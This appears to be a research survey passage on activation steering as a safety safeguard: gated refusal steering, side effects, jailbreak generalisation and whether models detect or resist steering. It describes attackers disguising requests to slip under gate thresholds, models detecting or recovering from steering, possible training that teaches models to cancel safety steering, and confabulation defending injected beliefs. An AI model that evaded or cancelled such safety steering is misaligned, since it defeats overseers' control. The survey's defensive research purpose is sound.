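A gate can take its signal from outside the model. In a simple version, O'Brien and colleagues used a separate language model with 7 billion parameters to classify each prompt, and they clamped the refusal feature at 12 only when the classifier labeled the prompt unsafe.

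The model then refused 85.9 per cent of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 9.1 per cent of safe ones. MMLU accuracy was 66.2 per cent, and arithmetic accuracy was slightly higher than without steering. The gate kept 73 per cent of the extra refusals of unsafe prompts that constant steering at the same strength produced, but only 5 per cent of the extra refusals of safe prompts. The rest of the gain was lost because the classifier labelled some unsafe prompts as safe. The classifier might miss more unsafe prompts on other test sets, because the WildGuard team also built the classifier and designed it for prompts like these.

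When a classifier judges a prompt unsafe, the service can either return a refusal itself or steer the model toward refusing. Returning a refusal takes less compute and ensures that every flagged prompt is refused, but a steered model may still answer a harmless prompt that the classifier flagged by mistake. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering for borderline prompts, where the classifier is unsure.

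Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, took the score from the model's own activations, so their gate needs no second language model. They use one direction, the condition vector **c**, to detect a kind of prompt and another, the behaviour vector **v**, to produce refusals:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + g\,\alpha\,\mathbf{v}, \qquad g = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s(\mathbf{h}) > \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

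Here α is the steering strength and θ is the threshold. The score *s* is the cosine similarity between the activation and its projection onto **c**, which works out as

$$s(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{|\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{c}|}{|\mathbf{h}|\,|\mathbf{c}|}$$

Suppose **c** is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. The activation (2, 1, 0) has a dot product of 2 with **c** and a length of about 2.24, so it scores 0.89 and the gate opens. The activation (0, 1, 5) scores 0.16, so the gate stays shut. Because the score is divided by the vectors' lengths, it depends only on the activation's direction, and doubling every number in the activation would not change it. In practice, Lee and colleagues also squash the projection with a non-linear function, which they say makes the gate more predictable.

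To build the condition vector for harmful requests, the researchers had a language model write 90 prompts for each of 45 categories of harm and paired each prompt with a harmless instruction. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and took the direction along which the two groups varied most. For the behaviour vector, they compared activations on answers that began with a refusal and answers that began with agreement. They then searched for the layers, threshold and side of the threshold that best separated the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones. In one model, harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones, so refusal steering turned on when a prompt scored below the threshold.

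They tested the gate on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build it. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

Adding the same behaviour vector without a gate raised refusals of harmless prompts too. With the gate, these models refused harmful requests about as often as Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta had trained for safety and refused 88.4 per cent of the same prompts. But this was an easy test of the gate, because the harmless prompts came from the same collection as those used to build it and were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro. Few were hard to classify, as a harmless question about a dangerous subject would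 be.

A developer can also reverse the gate and steer toward refusal whenever a prompt doesn't match the condition vector. A health assistant, for example, could use a vector for health questions. Lee and colleagues found that these gates also refused requests from four categories not used to build them, including gambling and malware. The method worked better when the permitted topic was very different from everything else, and it was less reliable for legal opinions, which overlap with other subjects. For a narrow product, the reversed gate has an advantage against adversarial users, because a harmful request has to resemble a permitted one as well as look harmless.

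### A gate that keeps watching

Lee and colleagues' gate stays open once the condition is met, even if the answer turns out to be harmless. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that can turn steering on and off during an answer. The method also uses an unusual SAE, and the results depend on both the SAE and the controller.

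Yeon and colleagues try to keep the SAE from splitting refusal over many features by linking entries of the activation that tend to rise and fall together. If $A_{uv}$ is the strength of the link between entries *u* and *v*, and $k_u$ is the total strength of all of *u*'s links, they add a penalty for each feature direction **d**:

$$E(\mathbf{d}) = \sum_{(u,v)} A_{uv}\left(\frac{d_u}{\sqrt{k_u}}-\frac{d_v}{\sqrt{k_v}}\right)^2$$

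If two entries are linked only to each other, with strength 1, a direction that gives both a weight of 0.7 has a penalty of zero, while one that gives them 0.7 and −0.7 has a penalty of 1.96. Training therefore favours directions that give linked entries similar weights. The team also trained the SAE to predict whether prompts were harmful, so unlike the SAEs described earlier, it learned from labels.

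They then scored the directions by how small this penalty was, how much they helped to predict harm, and whether steering with them reduced harmful answers without causing over-refusal. A direction had to do well on all three. The final set has about 5,200 directions across four layers. On a validation set, the share of harmful prompts refused exceeded the share of safe prompts refused by 90 percentage points with all the directions and by 55 with only the best one. This fits Assogba and colleagues' view that steering with very few features makes the method look less effective than it is.

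When a prompt arrives, a classifier uses its SAE features to assign it a risk score between 0 and 1. At 0.65 or above, the service returns a fixed refusal instead of having the model write a response. Below 0.30, the model answers without steering. For scores in between, the model starts to answer and the classifier scores the risk again at every token. Steering begins after two tokens in a row above 0.9 and stops after three in a row below 0.7.

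If the token scores run 0.85, 0.92, 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.65, 0.50, steering starts after the third token and ends after the seventh. The fourth score, 0.80, is too low to start steering but not low enough to stop it. Using different thresholds for starting and stopping keeps the controller from repeatedly switching steering on and off when the score hovers around one value.

The main tests used Llama-3-8B-base, a model without safety training, and JailbreakBench, which has both harmful and safe requests. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge. Llama Guard is a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe.

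| Version (all figures in %) | Harmful refused | Safe refused | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.6 | 10.8 | 74.6 | 79.4 |
| Graph SAE, no gates | 73.1 | 11.4 | 62.6 | 65.7 |
| Graph SAE, prompt gate only | 78.3 | 8.4 | 69.1 | 72.6 |
| Graph SAE, both gates | 84.6 | 5.7 | 70.4 | 74.7 |
| Ordinary SAE, both gates | 67.8 | 9.0 | 70.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama Guard on prompts and answers | 76.6 | 7.0 | 72.3 | 76.8 |

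The gates recovered most of the accuracy lost to constant steering and halved over-refusal. They also raised refusals of harmful prompts from 73.1 to 84.6 per cent, which is odd because a gate can only withhold steering. Yeon and colleagues write that steering without gates raises refusals of both harmful and safe prompts, but their figures for harmful prompts show the opposite. The most likely explanation is the fixed refusal above 0.65, in which case part of the controller's success would come from ordinary classification rather than steering.

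This also makes the comparison with the ordinary SAE harder to interpret. Yeon and colleagues credit the 17-point difference in refusals of harmful requests, and the lower over-refusal, to better steering directions. But the classifier that controls both gates uses the SAE's features as input, so a better SAE could equally have improved detection. Comparing the two SAEs on JailbreakBench without gates would help separate these effects, but the paper's main results include an ungated version only for the graph SAE.

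The controller slowed generation much less than Llama Guard did, from 208 tokens per second to 171 rather than 45. It also helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. The gap between that model's refusal rates on harmful and safe prompts in JailbreakBench grew from 54 to 72 percentage points.

Attackers who tailored their prompts to the model without seeing the steering system were still refused 71 per cent of the time. Refusals dropped to 52 per cent when the attacker also had the steering directions and thresholds. Even that figure may overstate the system's robustness, because the controller's on-off decisions are hard to optimize against directly and the attacker worked on a smoothed approximation of them. An attacker without inside knowledge could also disguise a request well enough to score below 0.30, in which case it gets no further checks, including from the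 gate that monitors the answer.

### Changes that shrink on harmless prompts

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, object that thresholds are chosen by trial and error, with no theory to say that they will spare harmless prompts. Their alternative has no switch. They multiply each activation by a learned matrix **Δ** and add the result:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lambda\boldsymbol{\Delta}\mathbf{h}$$

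The aim is a matrix for which **Δh** is close to zero on harmless prompts and close to a refusal direction **r** on harmful ones. To get the first property, Sheng and colleagues collect the activations of many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{H}_b$. They look for directions that none of these activations use, which together form what mathematicians call the null space. In practice, they decompose $\mathbf{H}_b\mathbf{H}_b^\top$ into eigenvectors and keep those with an eigenvalue of zero. If $\hat{\mathbf{U}}$ holds these eigenvectors, then

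$$\mathbf{P} = \hat{\mathbf{U}}\hat{\mathbf{U}}^\top$$

removes from any activation everything that lies along directions the harmless samples do use. Setting $\boldsymbol{\Delta}=\tilde{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}\mathbf{P}$ guarantees that **Δ** gives zero on every sample. The rest is a regression on the activations of harmful prompts, $\mathbf{H}_m$:

$$\min_{\tilde{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}}\;\left\|\tilde{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}\mathbf{P}\mathbf{H}_m-\mathbf{R}\right\|+\alpha\left\|\tilde{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}\mathbf{P}\right\|$$

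Every column of **R** is the refusal direction, and the term with α discourages large weights that would fit the training prompts too closely.

For example, suppose activations have three dimensions and the third entry is zero in every harmless sample. Then **P** keeps only the third entry. If a harmful prompt has the activation (2, 1, 4) and the refusal direction is (1, 1, 0), the regression can learn to add the refusal direction times a quarter of the third entry. Steering then adds the full refusal direction to the harmful prompt's activation and nothing to a harmless one at (3, 5, 0). A disguised request at (2, 1, 1) gets only a quarter of the refusal direction, which may be too little to make the model refuse.

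So the matrix still acts as a detector, but its response is graded, while a gate's is yes or no. Its guarantee covers only the harmless samples, so a new kind of harmless prompt with a third entry of 4 would get the full push toward refusal. With many thousands of varied samples, nearly every direction is likely to get some use, so a developer may have to count rarely used directions as unused. Counting more of them leaves more room to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but lets more of the push reach the harmless ones. Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer produced refusals more reliably than earlier steering methods across several jailbreaks and largely preserved general ability. Their plots also show the activations of harmless prompts barely moving under AlphaSteer, while a rival method called Surgical moved them noticeably.

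Activation capping is another way to make the change depend on the need for it. The developer chooses a direction **a** of length one and a limit τ, and corrects an activation only when its reading along **a** falls below the limit:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \max(0,\;\tau-\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{a}$$

With **a** = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a lower limit of 1.5, the activation (2, 1, 0) has a reading of 2 and stays unchanged. The activation (0, 1, 3) has a reading of 0.8, so capping adds 0.7 times **a** to raise the reading to 1.5. This is Wu and colleagues' minimal clamping applied to a direction that need not come from an SAE. Anthropic's 2026 work on an "assistant axis" uses it to limit how far a model's activations can drift from those of its usual assistant character. Capping makes only small changes to activations just below the limit, so a slight misreading there does little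 damage. The method fails if a model can produce harmful output while its reading stays within the permitted range.

### Sparing ordinary users

The main argument for selective steering is that harmful requests are rare. The hypothetical service described earlier has a million harmless conversations a day and a hundred harmful ones. At the rates O'Brien and colleagues measured on WildGuard, constant steering at 12 would refuse about 38 more of the harmful requests than no steering, but also about 623,000 more of the harmless ones. Steering only when the classifier flags a request would refuse about 28 more harmful requests and 31,000 more harmless ones than no steering. Real traffic would produce fewer false refusals, because some of WildGuard's safe prompts were written to look like jailbreaks. Still, few companies would choose constant steering when the gate would avoid more than half a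 million false refusals and let through only about ten more harmful requests.

Those ten requests are not a random sample, though, because a gate is most likely to miss well-disguised requests, which the model is also most likely to answer without steering. An adversarial user who can try many wordings will look for such cases. Constant steering has no detector to fool, whereas a gated model is no safer than one without steering once the user finds a wording that does not trigger the gate.

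Lowering the threshold catches more disguised requests but steers more harmless conversations, a tradeoff that developers of monitors face too. A developer could also steer weakly all the time and strongly only when the signal fires. Results from Phi-3 Mini suggest that constant weak steering can help without reducing accuracy much, since mild clamps stopped most of the optimized strings with little loss. The clamps did very little against the attacker that kept rewriting its request, so stopping that kind of user would still depend mainly on the signal firing.

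## How steering changes behaviour nobody meant to change

A gate controls when a model is steered but doesn't limit what the steering changes. A vector meant to reduce false statements may also shift a model's political answers or make it flatter users more, even when no one is attacking it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that developers usually look for these off-target effects only after steering, and only with a few hand-picked tests.

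### Why one change spreads

The simplest cause is overlap between directions. In the earlier toy case, adding three times (0.6, 0.8, 0) to an activation also raised the reading along (1, 0, 0) by 1.8. Overlap is mutual, so adding three times (1, 0, 0) would raise the reading along (0.6, 0.8, 0) by the same amount. If overlap were the whole explanation, whenever steering toward one behaviour strengthened another, steering toward the second would also strengthen the first.

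*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured how steering affected 67 behaviours in three open models. It found pairs of behaviours, A and B, in which steering toward A strengthened B but steering toward B weakened A. The similarity between two behaviours' steering directions explained at most 23 per cent of the side effects.

Much of the rest probably comes from later layers, whose outputs don't change in proportion to their inputs. Suppose a neuron outputs nothing until its input passes 3, then outputs the excess. If steering raises the input by 1, the neuron stays off on a prompt where its input was 1, but outputs 0.5 on a prompt where its input was 2.5. The same steering vector can therefore have a side effect on one prompt and none on another.

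*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether models can tell that someone has steered them, and found that Gemma3-27B does not always respond in proportion to the steering. The researchers subtracted one concept's vector from another's, then steered with the result and with its exact opposite. If the model responded in proportion, at most one of the two could make it more likely to report steering. But for 23 per cent of pairs of easily detected concepts, both made it more likely.

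Strong steering can also produce activations unlike any the model computed in training. Adding the toy vector to (2, 1, 0) increases the activation's length from 2.24 to 5.10. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes activations drifting from their natural length or direction as the steering gets stronger or its changes build up over many tokens. The text then becomes less fluent and more repetitive.

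It's less certain how much of the damage this drift explains. *Why Steering Works* (2026) simply assumes that it causes most of the lost ability. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) used a second model, which generates realistic activations, to move the steered activations of a small Llama model back toward their natural range. This gave a better balance between concept expression and fluency than SAE steering alone, so unnatural activations probably caused at least part of the problem.

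### Anthropic's study of social bias

*Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, October 2024) looked for off-target effects by steering Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20. The steered model answered two sets of exam questions, a test of nine kinds of social bias, and questions about abortion and immigration.

Between −5 and 5, steering had little effect on exam accuracy, whichever of the 29 features they used. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply.

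But off-target effects also appeared within the range. Turning up a feature that fires on discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10 per cent and its age-bias score by 13 per cent. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased the model's selection of anti-immigration answers by about 22 per cent, while a feature for immigration itself changed it by only 4 per cent. A developer who checked only exam accuracy would have missed these effects.

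Turning up either of two other features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature cut the age-bias score by 17 per cent but the overall bias score by only about 3 per cent. Accuracy on the bias test held steady with this feature and may have dropped slightly with the neutrality feature.

The study covered 29 features out of millions and used only multiple-choice questions. The team also steered the model while it read each question, so some effects may have come from the model misreading the question. In a small comparison on the political questions, prompting the model with written instructions had off-target effects similar to those of steering, so side effects alone are not a reason to prefer prompting.

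### Measuring entanglement

A later and broader study, *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), applied five steering methods to three small open models and tested them on 18 datasets covering nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning and moral judgement. The team steered the models to change refusal, reduce bias or reduce hallucination, then measured the effects on every other area.

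They call the unintended change entanglement. If $y_d$ is the score on dataset *d* before steering and $y_d'$ is the score afterwards, then over *n* datasets outside the target area

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_d (y_d' - y_d)^2}$$

Suppose three scores change by 0, 3 and −4 percentage points. The average change is close to zero, but entanglement is about 2.9 points, because squaring the changes stops the rise from cancelling the fall. Unintended improvements also count as entanglement, so a high value means that steering was imprecise, but not necessarily harmful.

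Entanglement was highest for moral and political judgement and for social behaviours such as flattery and favouring a brand. It averaged more than 10 points in these areas for Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 for the other two models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right, so a developer can't assume that a side effect in one model will be the same in another.

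Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on average, which seems hard to reconcile with the drop in accuracy that O'Brien and colleagues found in Phi-3 Mini. The results probably differ because Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a small amount. Strong clamps would probably have failed that check. When the team removed this check, entanglement often more than doubled.

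They also replaced the check with a gate like the one Lee and colleagues designed, which gave a better trade-off between the intended effect and entanglement for most goals. It worked poorly for bias, because questions about bias were too similar to the ordinary instructions used to calibrate it, and the gate opened too often. Even with the gate, steering Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting the text it was given made it more willing to answer harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral judgement.

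None of the five methods uses SAE features, so these figures apply to feature steering only by analogy. The benchmark also leaves out steering toward refusal, on the grounds that it makes a model refuse everything. This reason doesn't hold for Lee and colleagues' gated models, which still answered nearly all harmless prompts. The evidence doesn't cover the side effects of gated refusal on flattery or moral judgement.

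*The Rogue Scalpel*, a paper revised in February 2026, found that steering for harmless purposes raised some models' compliance with harmful requests from 0 per cent to a few per cent on average. A developer therefore has to repeat the safety tests after any change to the steering vectors, strength, layer or gate threshold, even one meant only to adjust tone, and after any update to the model. Combinations of vectors need their own tests, because later layers may respond to two vectors together in a way that neither causes alone, and ten optional vectors form 45 pairs before counting larger combinations.

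*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* presents a method that ranks likely side effects and predicts whether each behaviour will get stronger or weaker, before anyone steers the model. These forecasts could help a developer decide what to test first, but they cover only the behaviours that someone thought to include.

### Can a model detect steering?

Some models can report that they are being steered. In the usual experiment, researchers build a vector for a concept such as "dust", tell the model that they may inject a thought, and ask whether it detects one. On some trials they inject nothing, so a "yes" on those is a false alarm.

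In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether nine of Anthropic's Claude models could detect and name a concept injected as a vector. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make the model answer yes more often, so the vectors weren't simply pushing it to agree.

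The model did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. The model often failed to report weak injections, and very strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text.

How reliably a model reports an injection depends heavily on its training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that Gemma3-27B, before its training as an assistant, claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The paper also traced part of the detection mechanism in Gemma. Features soon after the injection respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that produce the default answer, "No".

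When the researchers weakened Gemma's tendency to refuse, its detection rate rose from 11 to 64 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 0 to 7 per cent. A model may therefore be computing the signal needed to report a detection even when its output reports nothing.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that these models detect steering specifically. They added trials that used only the prompt to push the model toward a concept, without injecting anything into its activations. Four open models often labelled these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish between the two. The models may only be detecting that something is odd. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which tested 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, similarly argues that models can detect an injection without identifying the concept.

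There is some evidence that models can locate an injection, as well as detect that something is odd. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three small models had to say which of ten positions in a text contained an injection, and all three beat the 10 per cent expected from guessing. They did poorly when the concept word was written at that position instead of injected, so they weren't just looking for an out-of-place word. For oversight, though, the distinction may not matter much, because a general signal that something is odd could be enough to change how a model behaves.

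It is also easy to train models to detect steering injections. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report these injections, then tested them on 121 new concepts.

| Model | Detection (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20 | 0 |
| Gemma3-27B before assistant training | about 40 | 42 |
| Gemma3-27B after assistant training | 11 | 0 |
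| Qwen 2.5 32B trained to detect steering | 95.5 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B trained to detect steering | 43.3 | 0 |

The Claude figure counts only trials in which the model also named the concept, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's theory, how easily a model detects steering depends on the size of the shift relative to how much activations normally vary in that direction. A shift of 4 is hard to detect where activations typically vary by 4, but easy where they vary by 0.5. As the theory predicts, detection rose steeply with strength. In Gemma 2 9B, it went from 0 per cent at a strength of 0.5 to 94 per cent at a strength of 2. The trained models also missed vectors that pointed in very different directions from those in their training, so learning to detect concepts like "London" may not teach a model to detect a refusal vector.

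Training models to detect steering did not help them resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of these models toward wrong answers to factual questions, and the steering succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the detection training than before. This was partly because the original models often produced garbled text under strong steering, while the trained ones gave fluent wrong answers. The training also lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on school arithmetic from 83 to 13 per cent.

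### Models that correct themselves

Models sometimes recover from steering without being asked about it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to explain everyday tasks and school topics while steering them toward unrelated SAE features. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation, although the steering was still on.

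Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted and improved its answer in only 3.8 per cent of about 4,900 trials, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1 per cent. None of the 7,892 answers produced without steering contained a restart. Adding an instruction to get back on topic raised Llama-3.3-70B's recovery rate to 14.8 per cent.

The model can restart its answer just from reading the text, without detecting anything in its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the opening of an off-topic answer, it restarted 7 to 13.5 per cent of the time, while the steered model in the same comparison restarted 2 to 3 per cent of the time.

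It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after correcting itself. In a separate test, the steered model's continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no earlier text, and 30.4 when they followed an on-topic passage from the unsteered model. Text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. Having on-topic text to continue from therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may explain the rest, or some internal process may counteract the steering. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction cut the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, so those features play some part.

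Steering can also make a model stand by a mistake. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's answer where it made no sense, and the model disowned it as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes similar behaviour in six reasoning models, which made up justifications for a false belief about what they had been asked to write.

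### How long steering would keep working

These results raise the possibility that future models will resist steering meant to keep them safe. McKenzie and colleagues did not test this. They steered the model toward something irrelevant, so the answer was visibly wrong. When a safeguard steers a model to refuse a harmful request, the refusal is a fitting response, and the model may have nothing to correct. It might recover more often when steering makes it refuse a harmless request, which would help users, but both ideas are conjecture.

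Further training is a more plausible threat. If a developer keeps training a model while steering it and rewards helpful answers, the model might learn to cancel the steering. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that training under active steering could produce real resistance, but they haven't tried it. Counting how often the model restarts its answer would not be a reliable check, because a model can drift back to its usual behaviour without an explicit correction. A developer would have to compare refusal rates with and without steering on each new version of the model.

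## How steered models handle disguised and unfamiliar requests

An unfamiliar jailbreak could get past a steering safeguard immediately, whereas further training could weaken it gradually. Developers can tune steering only on attacks they know about, and adversarial users keep finding new ones. How well the safeguard works against new jailbreaks depends partly on whether they have similar effects inside the model to known ones.

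Most of the attacks in these tests fall into three broad kinds. A framing attack keeps the harmful request word for word and surrounds it with other text, such as a role for the model to play. A rewriting attack rephrases the request. A revising attack uses the model's replies to improve the prompt, which makes it adaptive.

### Known and unknown jailbreaks

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) tested whether a steering vector built from one type of jailbreak also stops other types. If all jailbreaks work the same way inside a model, one vector should stop them all.

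*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that probes for predicting jailbreaks are less reliable on unfamiliar types of attack. The researchers applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict, from the last token of each prompt, which attempts would succeed. On familiar attack types, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time for three models and at least 70 per cent for two others. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful types out of training in turn. Accuracy on the missing type averaged less than 70 per cent in most cases and was often worse than guessing. The probes transferred better only in a Mistral model without safety training.

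Steering can have the same weakness. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaSteer, the matrix method described earlier, on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They graded each answer from 0 to 100 by how much harmful help it gave. When AlphaSteer was trained on one kind of attack, the average grade was 8.8 on that kind and 32.3 on five others, compared with 59.0 on those five without steering. Training on two more kinds hardly helped with the rest, which still averaged 29.6. Training on all six lowered the average to 5.9. About half of the protection therefore carried over to unfamiliar attacks.

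A fixed shift has no detector to fool, so it might do better than AlphaSteer against unfamiliar attacks.

### Comparing the same words in two contexts

Assogba and colleagues, from Apple and ETH Zurich, use a fixed shift in a method called CC-Delta. They start with pairs of prompts, one containing a harmful request alone and the other containing the same request inside a framing attack. They then compare features only on the tokens of the request. Because these tokens are the same in both prompts, any difference must come from the frame. Comparing whole prompts would also pick up features that respond to the frame's own vocabulary and layout.

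Suppose the request in pair *i* has *T* tokens. Write $\mathbf{z}_t$ for the feature strengths on token *t* when the request stands alone, and $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_t$ for the strengths on the same token inside the frame. The difference is

$$\mathbf{d}^{(i)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbf{z}_t - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \tilde{\mathbf{z}}_t$$

If a feature averages 10 on the request alone and 2 inside the frame, its difference is 8.

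The team discards any feature that changes in more than 95 per cent of the pairs, since it probably reflects something all the frames share, such as formatting. For each remaining feature, they use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences fall consistently on one side of zero. With tens of thousands of features, some would pass by chance, so they also apply a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5 per cent.

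They rank the features that pass by their standardized shift:

$$R_f = \frac{|\mathrm{median}(d_f)|}{\mathrm{std}(d_f)}$$

Differences of 3, 4 and 5 have a median of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so the score is 4. Differences of −6, 4 and 14 have the same median but a standard deviation of 10, so the score is 0.4. The ranking therefore favours features that respond consistently to the frame.

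The team steers the model by adding the fixed vector derived earlier, which combines the average differences of the chosen features, often tens to hundreds of them. This moves the activation back toward the value it would have without the frame, when the model is more likely to refuse. The developer can vary the number of features and the strength of the steering.

### Testing on unseen attacks

The study used four models trained as assistants, with 2 to 9 billion parameters each, and 808 harmful requests from two public collections. The team set aside half of the requests for testing. They applied 12 attacks to each request, six framing and six rewriting. Each attack had succeeded at least 30 per cent of the time on at least one model.

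CC-Delta can learn only from framing attacks, because the request has to appear unchanged in both prompts. The team used five of the six framing attacks to choose features and kept the sixth for testing, because its structure was the most unusual. More than half of the 4,848 test prompts therefore used attack types that the team had not used to choose features.

The researchers compared CC-Delta with an ordinary steering vector, made by averaging activation differences over whole prompts without an SAE. On the unseen attack types, CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better in all four models. Its advantage was largest in Llama 3.1 8B, where the ordinary vector severely damaged the model's usefulness. On the familiar types, the ordinary vector did better in Gemma 2 9B, so CC-Delta's main advantage is how well it generalises to unseen attacks.

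The next table shows safety across all 12 attacks, where 100 means the attacker got no harmful help. The CC-Delta column shows results for the safest setting that lowered no measure of usefulness by more than 10 percentage points. The three measures were knowledge (MMLU), fluency, and instruction following (IFEval). The reminder is a written instruction to behave responsibly, and the filter is OpenAI's moderation service, which checks prompts before the model sees them.

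| Model | No defence | Reminder | CC-Delta | Filter | IFEval with CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 63.3 | 82.2 | 65.7 → 56.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.5 | 84.3 | 81.1 → 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 74.1 | 82.5 | 84.5 → 77.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 70.4 | 78.9 | 80.2 → 72.8 |

At this limit, CC-Delta was safer than the reminder in three models but less safe in Llama. The reminder barely affected usefulness in any model. The filter was 8 to 19 points safer than CC-Delta in every model. As Assogba and colleagues emphasize, CC-Delta can reach higher levels of safety than the filter, but only if a developer accepts a larger loss of usefulness. The comparison somewhat favors the filter, because the team assumed that it had no effect on usefulness and did not count the harmless prompts it would block.

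Fine-tuning could also do better. In Qwen, latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes a model to behave safely while its activations are disturbed, scored 79.5 for safety and lowered no measure by as much as 4 points. It used about twice as much training data, and in Llama it lowered the instruction-following score from 84.5 to 17.4. Developers also can't turn it down afterwards, as they can with steering.

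### An attacker who reads the replies

In the adaptive test, a second language model revised its prompt up to 20 times in response to the target's replies. This attack was much more effective than the other 12 and reduced safety to about 20 when there was no defence. The table shows how much safety CC-Delta restored when the developer allowed larger losses on each measure of usefulness. The filter column gives the better of two results, one from checking prompts and the other from checking answers.

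| Model | No defence | CC-Delta, up to 10 points lost | Up to 25 | Up to 50 | Ordinary vector, up to 25 | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 67.5 | 92.9 | 48.4 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 25.2 | 34.1 | 77.2 | 22.4 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 | 88.8 | 18.3 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3 | 36.4 | 62.9 | 89.4 | 27.5 | 41.3 |

With losses of up to 10 points, CC-Delta stopped little of the attack and did worse than the filter in every model. With losses of up to 25 points, it was much safer than the filter in three models, but not in Gemma 2 9B. This is decent evidence that the chosen features matter for attacks quite unlike the five used to find them, but weaker evidence that CC-Delta would be usable in a product, because constant steering would impose those losses on every conversation.

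### Why instruction following suffers

In the first table's settings, steering lowered each model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, by less than 3 points, but it lowered instruction following by 7 to 9 points. As the team steered harder, safety rose and IFEval scores fell along a roughly straight line. A jailbreak often consists of elaborate instructions, so a model that follows instructions less closely will also be harder to jailbreak.

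Assogba and colleagues suggest that CC-Delta works because its features are tied to how jailbreaks work, which is hard to reconcile with the poor transfer that Kirch and colleagues found. But the steering may also protect against new attacks partly by making the model less responsive to complicated instructions of any kind, which would help against almost any jailbreak even if jailbreaks don't share a mechanism. Over-refusal alone can't explain this reduced responsiveness, because on OR-Bench, a large set of harmless requests that seem risky, the steered models' willingness to answer fell more slowly than their scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

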